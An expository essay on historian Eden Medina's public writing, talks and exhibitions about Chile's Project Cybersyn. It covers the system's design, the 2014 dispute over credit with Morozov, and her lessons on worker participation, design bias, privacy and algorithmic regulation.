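# Eden Medina's Public Writing and Talks on Project Cybersyn

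## Project Cybersyn and how Medina brought it to a general public

Project Cybersyn (SYNCO in Spanish) was a computer system that Salvador Allende's government began building in Chile in 1971 to monitor and help manage state-run industries. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the work before the system was complete. Eden Medina, a historian of technology at MIT, wrote the standard history of the project. Since 2012 she has also presented it to general audiences in magazines, podcasts and exhibitions, often drawing lessons from it about how societies should handle computing now.

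### A computer system for a nationalised economy

Chilean voters elected Allende in 1970 on a promise to build socialism within the constitution, with free elections and a free press. State control of the most important industries was central to his programme. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the twenty largest companies in Chile, according to Medina's Jacobin essay *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015). Her *Project Cybersyn* (2023) gives a lower count, with all the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industries passing to the public sector by that date. The larger figure presumably includes firms that the state ran without owning them. The government had little experience of managing these enterprises.

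CORFO, the Chilean State Development Corporation, led the nationalisation. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held its third-highest post, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer on 13 July 1971 to ask how to apply Beer's ideas to the nationalised sector. Beer answered within three weeks that he would give up any of his retainer contracts for the chance. His field was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures its own results and corrects its course. Beer applied this to firms and governments as management cybernetics, which he called the science of effective organisation. He wanted to know how a whole firm can stay stable while its parts keep their autonomy. Medina compares this to Allende's problem of extending the reach of the state while preserving civil liberties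 and democratic institutions.

Beer reached Santiago on 4 November 1971 and eight days later explained his plan to Allende in the presidential palace. In an excerpt from her book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), published in the arts magazine *Cabinet*, Medina relates that Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, readily followed the biological model behind the plan and then insisted that the system be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". People have come to judge Cybersyn by this standard, and Medina openly traces the phrase to a book that Beer published ten years after the meeting. Beer told her the story again in 2001, and his interpreter, Roberto Cañete, confirmed it to her in 2003.

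The system had four parts. A network of telex machines, which resemble typewriters and send and print text over telecommunications lines, carried figures from the factories to Santiago. The Cyberstride software checked those figures for abnormal changes and forecast how they would change. An economic simulator was to let officials try out long-term policies before adopting them. In the operations room, which was hexagonal and had seven chairs and wall screens, people were to use the data to make decisions. Beer first called the whole plan Cyberstride. In March 1972 it became Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy", and only the software kept the older name.

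By January 1973 the team had working prototypes of everything except the simulator. Allende had visited the operations room on 30 December 1972, sat in one of the chairs and pushed a button, but he never inaugurated it, although Beer had drafted a speech for the occasion. *Project Cybersyn*, from the radio programme 99% Invisible, describes a system that never got fully up and running. Factory data had started to arrive, slowly, and the room was finished but hardly used. The telex network was used more, and the government relied on it during the national strike of October 1972. Cybersyn was therefore put to some use even though it was never finished. This matters for Medina's public argument because some of her lessons rest on what the system did and others only on what Beer and the designers meant it to do.

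After the coup the military stopped the project and abandoned or destroyed what the team had made. One member of the armed forces stabbed each of the operations room slides with a knife. Other officers questioned the staff about the system, then lost interest. As Medina points out, a tool to help the state manage industry made no sense under a regime that by 1975 had decided to sell most of the nationalised firms.

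### The historian and her book

Medina came to history from engineering. MIT's profile, *Eden Medina*, lists a degree in electrical engineering from Princeton, a doctorate from MIT in the history and social study of science and technology, and a Master of Studies in Law from Yale. In a Spanish-language interview with Juan Álvarez, *El proyecto Synco y la informática social*, she recalls that an undergraduate course on gender and science fascinated her. She returned to that interest in her later writing about the operations room. She found Cybersyn by accident. Couyoumdjian's *Medina Eden, Cybernetic Revolutionaries* quotes the opening of her book, where she describes looking through MIT's library for material on computing in Latin America. She found little, but fragments of the Cybersyn story caught her attention.

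Medina taught informatics at Indiana University for years and directed its Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics. By 2021 she had moved to MIT, where she now heads the department of science, technology and society.

MIT Press published *Cybernetic Revolutionaries: Technology and Politics in Allende's Chile* in 2011. The publisher's summary (2011) describes it as a history of two utopian visions, one political and one technological, neither of which Chile fully realised. Medina's central claim is that political innovation can open technical possibilities. Allende's government was attempting a kind of socialism that had no model in any other country, so it had reason to support a kind of computing that no other country had built. In the 2023 article, she states that politics can also close off such possibilities, whatever the merits of the system. This is a fair caution against reading the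 end of Cybersyn as a technical failure, but it also means that the coup removed the evidence that would have shown whether the finished system worked.

The book won the Edelstein Prize, for the history of technology, and the Computer History Museum Prize. When the awards were announced in November 2012, Medina said in a press release that to understand technological development, we "must broaden our view of where technological innovation occurs", as the Indiana Daily Student reported in *Professor receives 2 awards for technology book* (2012). The Santiago publisher LOM released a Spanish edition in 2013, which brought the book to readers in Chile. A University of Santiago journal published a review of *Revolucionarios cibernéticos* (2014) the next year.

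### Magazines, podcasts and museums

Medina's first piece for general readers was the *Cabinet* excerpt of summer 2012. It tells the story from Flores's letter to the coup and lets readers draw their own moral. That autumn she gave a public talk at Scripps College in California. The college's announcement, *Eden Medina*, mentioned Cybersyn alongside Twitter and the Arab Spring, then the most familiar examples of computers and political change.

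The essay in *Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine, followed in April 2015, and here Medina moved from telling the history to giving advice. She wrote for readers on the left who wanted something other than Silicon Valley's account of technology, and she offered them five lessons:

1. The state and its priorities shape how people design and use technology, so a government can demand systems that serve workers and the wider public.
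2. Designers carry their assumptions about gender and class into their work, and a system meant to widen participation can still shut people out.
3. Older equipment, imaginatively combined, can solve problems at lower cost and with less waste.
4. Protection of privacy can decide whether a system that gathers data becomes abusive or promotes freedom.
5. Technology alone will not make a better world, and organisations and political processes have to change with it.

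Only the first and fourth of these lessons are mainly about how a state should use its power. In the second, Medina criticizes Cybersyn's makers, and in the fifth she warns against admiring the machinery too much. She calls the project "far from perfect" in the last lines, and the essay is less celebratory than its title suggests.

Broadcasts then took the story to people who would not read a socialist magazine or an academic book. *99% Invisible*, a radio programme and podcast about design, devoted an episode to it in October 2016. Its producers used a household thermostat to explain cybernetics, and Medina agreed with them that telex was a sort of early G-Chat. In August 2018 she spent an hour with the hosts of Greater Than Code, a podcast for software developers. The notes on the episode's page, *Eden Medina*, list "sociotechnical engineering" among the topics, which is her term for attempts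 to build political values into the form and function of a technical system. The podcast Ventricles followed that November with a 25-minute episode. Metacast's listing, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2018), presents it as an account of how political needs shape technologies and how technologies make new politics possible.

In May 2021 Paris Marx interviewed Medina for a show whose listeners are critics of the technology industry. The title, *Project Cybersyn Shows All Tech is Political*, is a blunter claim than any of the five lessons. In 2023, for the fiftieth anniversary of the coup, the publisher's online magazine, the MIT Press Reader, ran a long excerpt adapted from the book. Worcester Polytechnic Institute, an engineering university in Massachusetts, released the interview *Eden Medina on the role of science and technology* on its Latin American studies podcast, Crossing Fronteras, on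 24 April 2024. The interview covers Cybersyn, her newer research on the use of forensic science in the search for truth after dictatorship, and her thoughts on AI in teaching.

Medina's largest recent public project is an exhibition, *How to Design a Revolution: The Chilean Road to Design*, which she curated with Hugo Palmarola and Pedro Ignacio Alonso. It opened in Santiago in 2023 at the Centro Cultural La Moneda, which announced it as part of the commemoration of the coup. The exhibition covers graphic and industrial design under Allende, so visitors see Cybersyn as one product of a wider movement. It was in Barcelona from July to November 2025, where, according to the city council's *Design, technology, and revolution*, activities invited the public to imagine how technology could change democracy and citizen participation today. Frankfurt's Museum Angewandte Kunst lists it in the programme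 of WDC 2026, the city's year as World Design Capital. A book of essays came out in 2024, and the architecture magazine KoozArch published Medina's chapter on the operations room as *How to manage a national economy*. Filmed interviews in Spanish, recorded in Santiago in January 2024, are in the online archive of On Architecture.

### The dispute over credit

In October 2014, between the *Cabinet* excerpt and the *Jacobin* essay, historians quarrelled in public over who deserved credit for the story. The 13 October issue of the *New Yorker* included "The Planning Machine" by Evgeny Morozov, a well-known technology critic who was then a doctoral student in the history of science at Harvard. Morozov retold Cybersyn's history and linked it to the current enthusiasm for big data. He named Medina once, as the author of an "entertaining history" of the project.

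Nathan Ensmenger, a historian of computing and a colleague of Medina's at Indiana, complained about Morozov's article on the mailing list of SIGCIS, an association of historians of computing. He called it essentially a retelling of her work with almost no attribution, and he used the word plagiarism. Sharon Traweek (2014), in *historians & journalists/erasure & credit/Medina & Mills*, endorsed his message and asked for a campaign to win Medina credit from the magazine. The historian Lee Vinsel (2014), in *An Unresolved Issue*, demanded a public apology but did not allege plagiarism himself, and he had seen nobody claim that Morozov copied her wording. He objected that the article was so close to the book that even scholars could not tell the two apart.

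Thomas Haigh (2014) made the most specific accusation in a satire, *Evgeny Morozov, Author of the Quixote?*, which compared Morozov to the Borges character who sets out to write *Don Quixote* again, word for word. Haigh listed remarks by Ángel Parra and Tomás Kohn in Morozov's *New Yorker* article that matched what they had told Medina in 2008 interviews. Another remark, which her book credits to her 2006 interview with Raúl Espejo, appeared in the article as something that one of Cybersyn's directors said at the time.

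Morozov defended himself in two posts on Tumblr. He wrote that the piece was a review essay and that it did mention the book under review. He also said that much of his detail came from his own research, which included reading Beer's papers in Liverpool, corresponding with Beer's former colleagues and interviewing Flores. Janet Browne, who chaired his department at Harvard, supported him in *historians and journalists*. She said that he had researched the piece independently, and that several pages, including comments on Medina's book, had been cut for space. Vinsel replied in *@EvgenyMorozov @NewYorker #ShowUsTheMissingPages*, calling on Morozov and the magazine to publish those pages. He added that other essays in the same *New Yorker* series named the author under review twenty times, and in one case thirty-eight.

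Morozov's archival work is a good answer to anyone who thought he had read only one book. It is a weaker answer to Haigh, because the papers Beer left behind could not have included interviews Medina recorded in 2008. If the missing pages gave Medina fuller credit, some of the blame would shift from Morozov to his editors.

Ted Byfield revived the complaint in June 2026 on nettime, a mailing list for criticism of internet culture, after Geert Lovink praised *The Santiago Boys*, Morozov's later podcast series about Cybersyn. In *Interview with German Media Theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff on Cybernetics and Criticism*, Byfield (2026) retold the events of 2014 and objected that the podcast's ten hours of audio never name Medina, "unless I missed something". He acknowledged that an accusation does not prove guilt. In Cenital's *Salvador Allende quiso crear una internet socialista*, an interview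 about the series, however, Morozov credits Medina with rediscovering the project some fifteen years earlier.

In the same nettime thread, José-Carlos Mariátegui (2026) defended the podcast as the product of years of original research, with more than a hundred interviews and new archival work. The Santiago Boys' *Media sheet* lists more than 200 interviews over two years. Mariátegui also declined to choose between Medina and Morozov. In 2007, four years before Medina's book, the Chileans Enrique Rivera and Catalina Ossa were already reconstructing a chair from the operations room and recording the memories of surviving participants. Byfield replied the same day that he had never meant to suggest Medina owned the subject, and that Morozov had plainly added serious research to it.

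## The state, the workers and the people left out of the design

Allende made higher employment central to his economic plan, which ruled out using computers to replace factory workers, one of the usual reasons for introducing them. His government also wanted workers to help run their plants, and it wanted economic decisions to draw on their knowledge. In the Jacobin essay, Medina bases her lesson about the state on these commitments. She argues that they allowed Beer to think of the computer as a way of giving workers power.

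### Beer's proposal and Braverman's factories

In a December 1972 report, "One Year of (Relative) Solitude", Beer argued that workers, rather than managers or government technocrats, should control Cybersyn, and that they should help design it. Cyberstride measured each factory against a model of its production, essentially a flow chart with quantities, so whoever drew up the model decided which activities were worth tracking. Beer wrote that nobody was better qualified to model a factory than "the man whose life is spent working in it", a line Medina quotes in the MIT Press Reader. Workers who used their heads as well as their hands would also feel less alienated from their labour, and Beer counted alienation among Marx's most influential ideas.

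Medina contrasts Beer's optimism with the findings of Harry Braverman, whose *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) became a classic study of work under American capitalism. Braverman found that computer-controlled machinery took the skill out of jobs, even in engineering. In offices, computers made the work more routine and made it easy for managers to count how much each operator did. Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, had worried about automation twenty years earlier. He called automatic machinery the economic equivalent of slave labour, because anyone who competed with it would have to accept a slave's conditions. In her book, Medina attributes Beer's optimism partly to the system he was building, which did not automate labour, and partly to Chilean socialism, which let him imagine a larger role for workers than Braverman could observe in the United States.

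The comparison is useful but uneven. Braverman described machines already in use, while Beer described an arrangement he hoped to see. Cybersyn was also not much of a test of deskilling, since it collected figures about production and did not change the work itself. Braverman's worry about monitoring is more relevant. One of Cybersyn's daily indexes measured "social unease" by the proportion of a factory's employees who were absent that day, as Medina notes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), her journal article on how Allende's socialism shaped the system. The index covered a whole factory and did not single out individuals, unlike the monitoring in Braverman's offices. Still, it gave the government information about workers that they had not chosen to report.

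It is also unclear how much of the proposal came from the state. The government's own efforts on participation relied on new committees and elected worker representatives, while Beer, a hired consultant, turned to computers. Medina writes in Jacobin that a state can "require (and inspire)" technologists to serve the wider public. On worker control, the Chilean state did more to inspire technologists than to require anything of them. Raúl Espejo, who directed the project, and Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, could not even compel state-run factories to adopt Cybersyn.

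### Sociotechnical engineering and its weak point

In the introduction to her book, which the P2P Foundation reproduces, Medina uses "sociotechnical engineering" to mean designing a technology together with the social and organisational relationships around it, so that the whole upholds a distribution of power that suits a political project. By this definition, Cybersyn's design included arrangements between people, such as who made the factory models and who answered the warnings, as well as the telex lines and software. If those arrangements changed, the same equipment could support a different distribution of power, including a totalitarian one. By Beer's account, members of the Chilean opposition separated the technology from these arrangements when they wrote to congratulate him on the design, except for its emphasis on worker participation.

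Medina writes that Beer failed to consider that putting workers' knowledge into software might eventually take power away from them, especially if the political context changed. Managers depend less on the people who know how a plant really runs once a computer model contains that knowledge. Chile's coup came nine months after Beer's report, but the military had no use for the system, so the coup tested neither Beer's hope nor Medina's fear.

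Medina raises a further objection in the book but not in the magazine essay. Beer wrote of giving control to "the workers", but in practice some particular workers would have had to exercise it. Juan Espinosa and Andrew Zimbalist, who studied participation in Allende's Chile, wrote that representatives have usually grown apart from the people they represent and become privileged administrators. Medina concludes that Beer's proposal was impossible as he put it, even if workers had all the necessary skills. This seems a little too strong, since elected representatives can serve their members badly and still serve them better than a ministry would. But her objection does show that Beer proposed giving workers control without working out how they would make decisions.

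### Who modelled the factories

Engineers and operations research scientists, who apply mathematical methods to running organisations, had been modelling the factories for months by the time Beer wrote his report. They travelled to plants around the country, met workers and managers, picked out a handful of critical variables, drew flow charts of production and turned these into code on punch cards. They also decided how much time a factory would get to correct a fault before the warning went to a higher level. The team planned to connect thirty enterprises by August 1972. By May 1973 the system included more than a hundred, about 27 per cent of the nationalised industries.

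Worker modelling therefore remained largely a proposal. A reader of the first lesson in Jacobin could easily miss this. Medina (2015) makes much the same case in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, an article for a cybernetics journal, but there she says explicitly that operations research scientists set the range of values that counted as normal.

The engineers had explicit instructions to work with committees of workers, but Medina found that they often treated the workers with condescension, or ignored them and dealt directly with management. Many played down the project's politics and emphasised its technical merits, which helped them to avoid labour disputes. The team drew up training programmes for workers, but these ended before they could have any effect, and most workers never learned that the system existed. In February 1973 Beer told an audience that he was designing his systems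 in consultation with Chilean workers, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what his engineers were doing.

Some of the team saw the problem at the time. One member, who modelled textile plants, reported never having seen a manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and thought that factories accepted Beer's tools only to make traditional management more effective. "It is not even a halfway revolution," this colleague wrote. Another participant argued in a paper that workers should have channels to every level of the system, but should also learn to accept expert advice and so "avoid confusion of their role". The state-appointed manager of MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, gave a more favourable account. He said that charting the plant's vital figures motivated employees, who used them as a basis for bonuses and to encourage collective rather than individual output.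 This is some evidence that workers could use the data, but it comes from a manager and does not show that they had any control over the system.

Cybersyn's modellers used time analysis, a technique developed in capitalist industry that puts efficiency ahead of the quality of life on the shop floor. Medina compares their methods to Taylorism, the approach to factory production that gave management more control over labour, and warns that the team could have built the same relations between management and labour into a computer model without meaning to. The systems theorist Werner Ulrich made a related complaint in 1981, arguing that Cybersyn was based on a narrow idea of worker participation and benefited the state more than the workers. Ian Erik Smith, who reviewed Medina's book for the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate* in 2015, considered her account sympathetic to the project, which makes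 the unflattering evidence in her work more persuasive.

The state's priorities shaped what the designers aimed at and kept automation off the agenda, but they had much less effect on how engineers behaved inside a factory. Of the things the team built, the armrest of a chair best shows the concern for workers.

### The operations room

Gui Bonsiepe, the German designer who led the state's industrial design group, at first doubted that the operations room needed a designer. He recalled in the 99% Invisible episode telling Beer that some tables, some chairs and a projector would do. Beer ruled out a table because people were meant to make decisions in the room, not sit reading reports. According to Medina's chapter in KoozArch, early sketches had three, five or ten chairs, and some showed a circular room. The building's constraints led the designers to a hexagon, with displays on every wall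 except the one with the entrance.

The designers settled on seven chairs, arranged in an inward-facing circle so that no one sat at the head. An odd number prevented tied votes, and seven also reflected the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can handle between five and nine channels of information. The chairs were white fibreglass shells that swivelled on metal bases. The left armrest held an ashtray and a place for a drink, and the right held ten geometric buttons.

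A visitor going round the room came first to a small kitchen and then to the main displays, one large screen above three smaller ones. The next wall had two panels for economic emergencies, with coloured blocks showing how far up the hierarchy each warning had travelled. A framed diagram of Beer's theory of organisation hung beyond these panels. The team called it "Staffy", and some of them found it too complicated to be useful. The last display was a metal board on which people could move magnets representing parts of the economy, a simple substitute for the simulator.

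The buttons worked like a menu. Pressing one of the three square buttons in the top row changed the list of options on the large screen. The list showed which buttons in the second row would bring up a chart, a photograph of a factory or a set of figures on the screens below. In the bottom row, one button locked out the other chairs while someone was using the displays, and another started the process again.

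These screens showed images from slide projectors behind the wall, connected by wires under the floor, with no computer driving them. The occupants could see only what somebody had already put on a slide. Graphic designers drew the flow diagrams by hand. A person behind the wall looked after the projectors, spoke to the occupants by intercom and changed the printed strips that announced emergencies. Medina told 99% Invisible that the room presented an "image of modernity" and that it took a great deal of human labour to keep up the illusion. The designer Rodrigo Walker recalled that when President Allende tried the buttons on a hot December day, the projectors "went crazy" and showed the wrong slides.

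### Whom the buttons let in

The designers chose large buttons because they assumed Chilean workers had no experience with keyboards. Beer said this made the room suitable for workers' committees and kept it from becoming a "sanctum sanctorum for a government elite". The state's priorities did shape the hardware here, and Medina's Jacobin article credits the team with an awareness of class.

Senior officials could not type either, because they had secretaries to do it for them. Beer wrote that a keyboard would "insinuate a girl between themselves and the machinery", when the occupants needed to deal directly with the machine and with each other. The buttons let factory workers who had never typed use the machine, and removed the need for a female typist. Beer added that a man could thump them to make a point, which Medina reads as encouraging masculine ways of arguing. She concludes that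 the design reflected the team's beliefs about who would hold power in the new Chile: male factory workers and male officials would make decisions, and women and clerical workers would not. In the 2006 article, she writes that "worker" continued to mean someone employed in a factory.

Beer thought of the typist as an obstacle between the user and the machine, and it does not seem to have occurred to him that she might be the user. One could object that the buttons took no power from secretaries, who would have been in the room only to type for somebody else, and that nothing in the design stopped a woman from pressing them. Medina herself points out that the surviving photographs of people in the room show women and children. But the room was hardly used, so Beer's words are better evidence than the photographs of who would have made decisions there.

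The point about thumping is weaker, at least for the room as built. The designers planned buttons that stood 32 millimetres high and travelled 20 millimetres when pressed, but they could not get the parts. The finished buttons lay almost flush with the armrest and moved 3 millimetres. Medina also reports that people found the controls difficult to navigate, so it is unclear how much the buttons would have helped a worker on a first visit.

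The design still depended on typing. Every factory figure reached Santiago through a telex machine, which has a keyboard, and an operator then had to enter it into the computer. The team had moved the keyboard, and whoever worked it, out of the room where people were to make decisions. The people who made the slides also worked outside that room. One of them was a woman, the graphic designer Pepa Foncea, who helped create the data displays. Medina discusses the hidden labour and the missing secretaries separately, but they belong together because in both cases the room depended on people who had no seat in it.

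Medina gives this lesson less weight in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, published in the same year as the Jacobin essay. The journal article also offers five lessons, but design bias is not among them. It mentions gender in one sentence of the conclusion and leaves "a more critical analysis" for later work. It therefore presents the hopeful argument about the state without the example that most complicates it.

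Including the example strengthens the argument. Allende's government asked for a system that served workers, and the designers pictured a worker as a man in a factory. A state can turn designers' attention to a group they would otherwise have neglected, but the designers can still leave out everyone who doesn't fit their idea of that group. Medina's advice in Jacobin to stay vigilant about bias is sensible but vague. Beer made a more definite proposal for the factories, where he wanted the people who did the work to help design the system. If the team had followed the same rule for offices, it would have had to ask secretaries how the room should work, and some of them might well have wanted the keyboard.

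## Limited data, privacy and democratic control

Medina bases her fourth lesson, about privacy, on how few figures Cybersyn's telex operators sent the government from each factory every day. She argues in Jacobin that the designers built protection against abuse into the system. She mostly uses "privacy" to mean a factory's freedom to run its own affairs without officials in Santiago watching everything that happens there.

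### One factory's figures

A factory's indexes typically covered raw materials, energy and attendance. Medina's two 2015 articles give ten to twelve indexes per factory. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina 2014), the Spanish translation of her 2006 article, gives about five, so the number may have grown as the work went on.

In his early reports, Beer promised real-time control, but the team struggled to maintain even a daily cycle. They began on an IBM 360/50 mainframe and moved to a less busy Burroughs machine when processing delays passed 48 hours. Staff also had to keep reminding managers to send their data.

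Cyberstride compared each figure with the range engineers had set as normal and passed on only the figures that looked important. It used Bayesian forecasting, a statistical method that revises estimates as new data come in. Medina explains in the MIT Press Reader that the software tried to predict whether an unusual figure was a passing anomaly, a step to a new level, or the start of a linear or exponential trend.

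Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers have set a range of 40 to 60 tonnes for a cotton mill's stock of raw cotton. The mill reports 50 tonnes on Tuesday and 38 on Wednesday. If a lorry is late, the stock should soon return to about 50. If the mill has lost a storeroom, the stock will stay near 38. A linear trend would give 26 tonnes on Thursday, a further fall of 12 tonnes, while an exponential trend would give about 29, a further fall of 24 per cent.

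Thursday's figure is 37. A Bayesian method multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of seeing a figure near 37 if that explanation were true, then scales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

| Explanation | Forecast for Thursday (tonnes) | Probability on Wednesday | Chance of a figure near 37 | Probability on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing anomaly | 50 | 60% | 1% | 9% |
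| Step | 38 | 20% | 30% | 86% |
| Linear trend | 26 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Exponential trend | 29 | 10% | 3% | 4% |

One more day's figure is enough to make the late lorry an unlikely explanation. Somebody at the mill would still have to find out about the storeroom, because the software could not provide that information.

Beer called the warning an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It was designed to go first to the mill's *interventor*, its government-appointed manager, who had a set time to deal with the problem in any way they chose. If the engineers had allowed three days and the stock was still below 40 tonnes on Saturday, the warning would go up to CORFO's textile committee, and then to CORFO's general management if the committee could not solve the problem. Senior officials would take the hardest cases to the operations room. Beer described setting these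 time limits as "designing freedom". A longer limit gave the factory more autonomy but also gave a shortage more time to spread to other plants.

### What the government could not see

If 150 enterprises each sent ten to twelve indexes a day, Santiago would receive 1,500 to 1,800 numbers daily, compared with 150,000 if each sent a thousand. Medina notes that nobody in a factory could follow thousands of indexes a day, and that a short list also helped the software pick out the most pressing emergencies. The short list left most of a factory's activity invisible to the government. Officials could learn that the mill was low on cotton, but not what its workers said to each other or which of them came in late.

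Medina contrasts this with Soviet economic cybernetics, which she describes as collecting large amounts of factory data and sending it to a centralised hierarchy of computer centres. Cybersyn, she writes, "accomplished the same task" with its few indexes, because the modellers took more care in deciding which ones mattered. That claims too much for an unfinished system, which never had the chance to show that it could coordinate a whole industrial sector. Cybersyn also had a central computer and a hierarchy of committees, but it left out far more data. In the journal version of the argument, Medina admits that Chile's limited technology made this necessary. She adds that people today can choose to be as selective.

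### Algorithmic regulation

Medina wrote that journal version, *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* in *Kybernetes*, partly in answer to Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books. In his chapter *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, in *Beyond Transparency* (2013), O'Reilly argued that governments should regulate more like an autopilot or a spam filter. They would choose an outcome, measure in real time whether they were achieving it, let algorithms make adjustments as data came in, and periodically check whether the algorithms were correct.

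Medina finds nearly all of this in Chile forty years earlier. The government wanted higher industrial production, measured it through the telex network as quickly as its equipment allowed, and used Cyberstride to alert officials and managers, who could then change course. There was little opportunity to check the algorithms before the coup, but Medina finds it easy to imagine the team doing so if Allende had stayed in power. She acknowledges that this is guesswork and calls Cybersyn a thought experiment as well as a historical example.

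The missing step matters a good deal for Medina's argument about freedom. If the engineers had set the cotton mill's minimum too high, the interventor would have received false alarms, and CORFO would have had grounds to step in whenever the mill failed to clear them. Only a review of the ranges could have corrected this, and there is almost no evidence in Cybersyn's history of how such a review would have gone.

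O'Reilly and Medina also disagree about how to prevent abuse. O'Reilly accepts that officials may find new uses for data collected for another purpose, and he mentions agencies that asked for the National Security Agency's terrorism data to fight ordinary crime. He would keep collecting data but strictly limit its use. Medina wants people to ask first what data a task requires.

Her modern examples are closer to O'Reilly's position than this suggests. She cites the panel that President Obama appointed after the 2013 revelations about American telephone surveillance, which recommended that phone companies hold the records and that the government obtain particular ones by court order. She also cites openPDS, an MIT system that stores all the data from a person's devices in one place and answers only specific queries. A music service, for example, might learn only the last ten songs someone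 played. Both arrangements restrict who sees the data, but the data still exist. O'Reilly suggests that a system for catching speeding drivers need not store a car's location while the driver keeps to the limit, which is much like Cyberstride passing over a normal figure.

### The charge of control by computer

On 7 January 1973 the *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, ran a story headlined "Chile Run by Computer". As Medina relates in *Cabinet*, it reported that Chile had secretly put into operation the first computer system designed to control an entire economy. The *St. Petersburg Times* in Florida reprinted the article with a cartoon of a mainframe watching a small man in a Mexican sombrero through binoculars. In Chile, the magazine *Qué Pasa* said that Allende's coalition "Controls Us by Computer" and would use the system for political strategy as well as economic ends. Another weekly,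 *Ercilla*, called it Mr Beer's "Big Brother".

*New Scientist* said in an editorial that if Beer succeeded, he would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history". The American computing expert Herb Grosch then wrote to the magazine that he did not believe anyone could build such a model in a few months with Chile's primitive equipment. He was glad, for humanity's sake, that it was still only a nightmare.

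In *Cabinet*, Medina attributes the coverage to Cold War fears and to the Chilean opposition's wider attack on Allende. In *Jacobin*, she adds that the critics misunderstood the system, which could not show the government most of what went on in a factory and let officials intervene only after the factory had failed to fix a problem. She is right about the *Observer*, since the prototypes of January 1973 were not running Chile's economy. The charge of secrecy is harder to dismiss because most workers never learned that the system existed, though this does not amount to a government plot to hide it.

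Beer shared the worry of Allende's enemies, warning in 1973 that his tools could become instruments of oppression if an old system of government took them over separately. That same year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems, presumably for reasons other than worker participation. Allende also gave critics evidence they could use when he told the French writer Régis Debray that he favoured a centralised economy in which firms would carry out production plans set by the government.

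### How well the safeguards would have held

The time limit was a rule that the government, which gained from intervening, could have changed. CORFO could have cut the cotton mill's three days to one, or to none. The mill had no way to object and did not decide what counted as an emergency. Werner Ulrich made this point in 1981, and Medina accepts it in a note to the *Kybernetes* article.

The team also may not have followed the rule at all. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office received the factories' data each afternoon, processed them and sent the results straight to CORFO, without anyone notifying the interventors first. Medina reports this in the 2006 article and suggests that it may have happened because the work was unfinished. The account rests on one man's memory in an interview many years later, but he was well placed to know. The Jacobin essay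 leaves it out and says that the designers had engineered the protections into the system.

Limited technical capacity was the firmer of Cybersyn's two safeguards, because no official could remove it by decree. The government could not have watched thousands of indexes from every plant even if it had wanted to. But this protection was an accident of its time, and cheap sensors and computers have since removed it everywhere. A mill today could weigh its cotton every minute and record when each worker enters and leaves, and a ministry could store all the data at little cost. Medina concedes in *Kybernetes* that technology "no longer provides a form of built-in protection" and says people therefore need to be more vigilant about privacy.

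The time limit protected the interventor, who was also a government appointee. It gave the interventor three days to deal with the shortage without interference from CORFO, but it did not protect the mill's workers from the interventor. Medina writes only that the layer of privacy "could have allowed" workers to take part in economic management without overbearing officials. It would not have helped them unless they already had some power in their factory.

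Still, a waiting period does not require old equipment. A legislature could give a local authority, school or hospital a fixed time to correct a problem before a ministry sees its detailed records. This would protect anyone only if the ministry could not shorten the period on its own.

### Opening the program to the people it affects

Medina discusses who sets such rules under the heading of algorithmic transparency. In *Kybernetes* this lesson replaces the one on design bias, while in *Jacobin* it gets only a few sentences at the end of the lesson on privacy. The journal article also has more on current abuses, including American courts' use of software to predict whether an offender will commit another crime. The legal scholar Sonja Starr found that such tools take account of where people live and how poor they are, and companies often keep secret how the software works.

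If workers had built the factory models, as Beer proposed, they would have known what Cyberstride measured in their plant and why. Medina thinks they could also have opened up "the black box of the computer", a benefit Beer did not mention. She says this was true only in theory because of the coup. The coup can't be the whole reason, because engineers, not workers, were setting nearly all the alert values while Allende was still in office. Building a factory model also wouldn't have taught workers Bayesian statistics. A worker at the cotton mill could say at once whether 40 tonnes was a sensible minimum, but would need help to understand how the software had ruled out a late lorry.

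For Medina, democratic control means more than being able to read the program. Drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", she concludes that code that shapes people's lives should not belong to engineers and programmers alone. O'Reilly wanted officials to update regulations constantly, as programmers update code. Medina instead proposes that algorithms should work more like law, which societies have developed over time through the democratic process. She also calls for organisations that can ensure data collection and use do not infringe civil rights.

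At the mill, this might mean that an elected body approves the range, the three days and the list of people who receive the warning. Medina does not design such a body. But her proposal would do more for privacy than anything in Cybersyn, because CORFO could no longer change the rules by itself.

Katharina Loeber, a historian at the University of Cologne, is less hopeful about transparency. In *Big Data, Algorithmic Regulation, and the History of the Cybersyn Project* (2018), she argues that even programmers cannot fully understand large programs, which rely on large amounts of other people's code. She adds that publishing the code would not help most citizens, and that only simple results can be checked with pencil and paper. She still thinks it is worth demanding more openness and asking who profits from the lack of it. Her objection is weaker for a system like Cybersyn, where the choices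 that mattered most to a factory were a few ranges and time limits that anyone could debate.

### Did big data begin in Chile?

Morozov's *New Yorker* article, which set off the dispute over credit, connected Cybersyn to the data industry. According to Greg Grandin's reply in The Nation, *The Anti-Socialist Origins of Big Data* (2014), Morozov saw in Allende's project the beginnings of Amazon's "anticipatory shipping", Uber and new schemes for algorithmic regulation. A teaser for the article used the phrase "the socialist origins of big data".

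Loeber rejects the link. She quotes Morozov's description of the big data method as gathering as much relevant data as possible from as many sources as possible, analysing them in real time and deciding on the basis of current circumstances. She objects to the word "relevant" because big data, she says, means storing everything, including what seems irrelevant at first. A Cybersyn run on that principle would have recorded how often workers went to the lavatory. This is a good point about the quantity of data and supports Medina's reading, but it does not address the rest of the comparison. Cybersyn did try to steer by frequent measurement and quick correction, as Medina says when she calls it an early case of algorithmic regulation.

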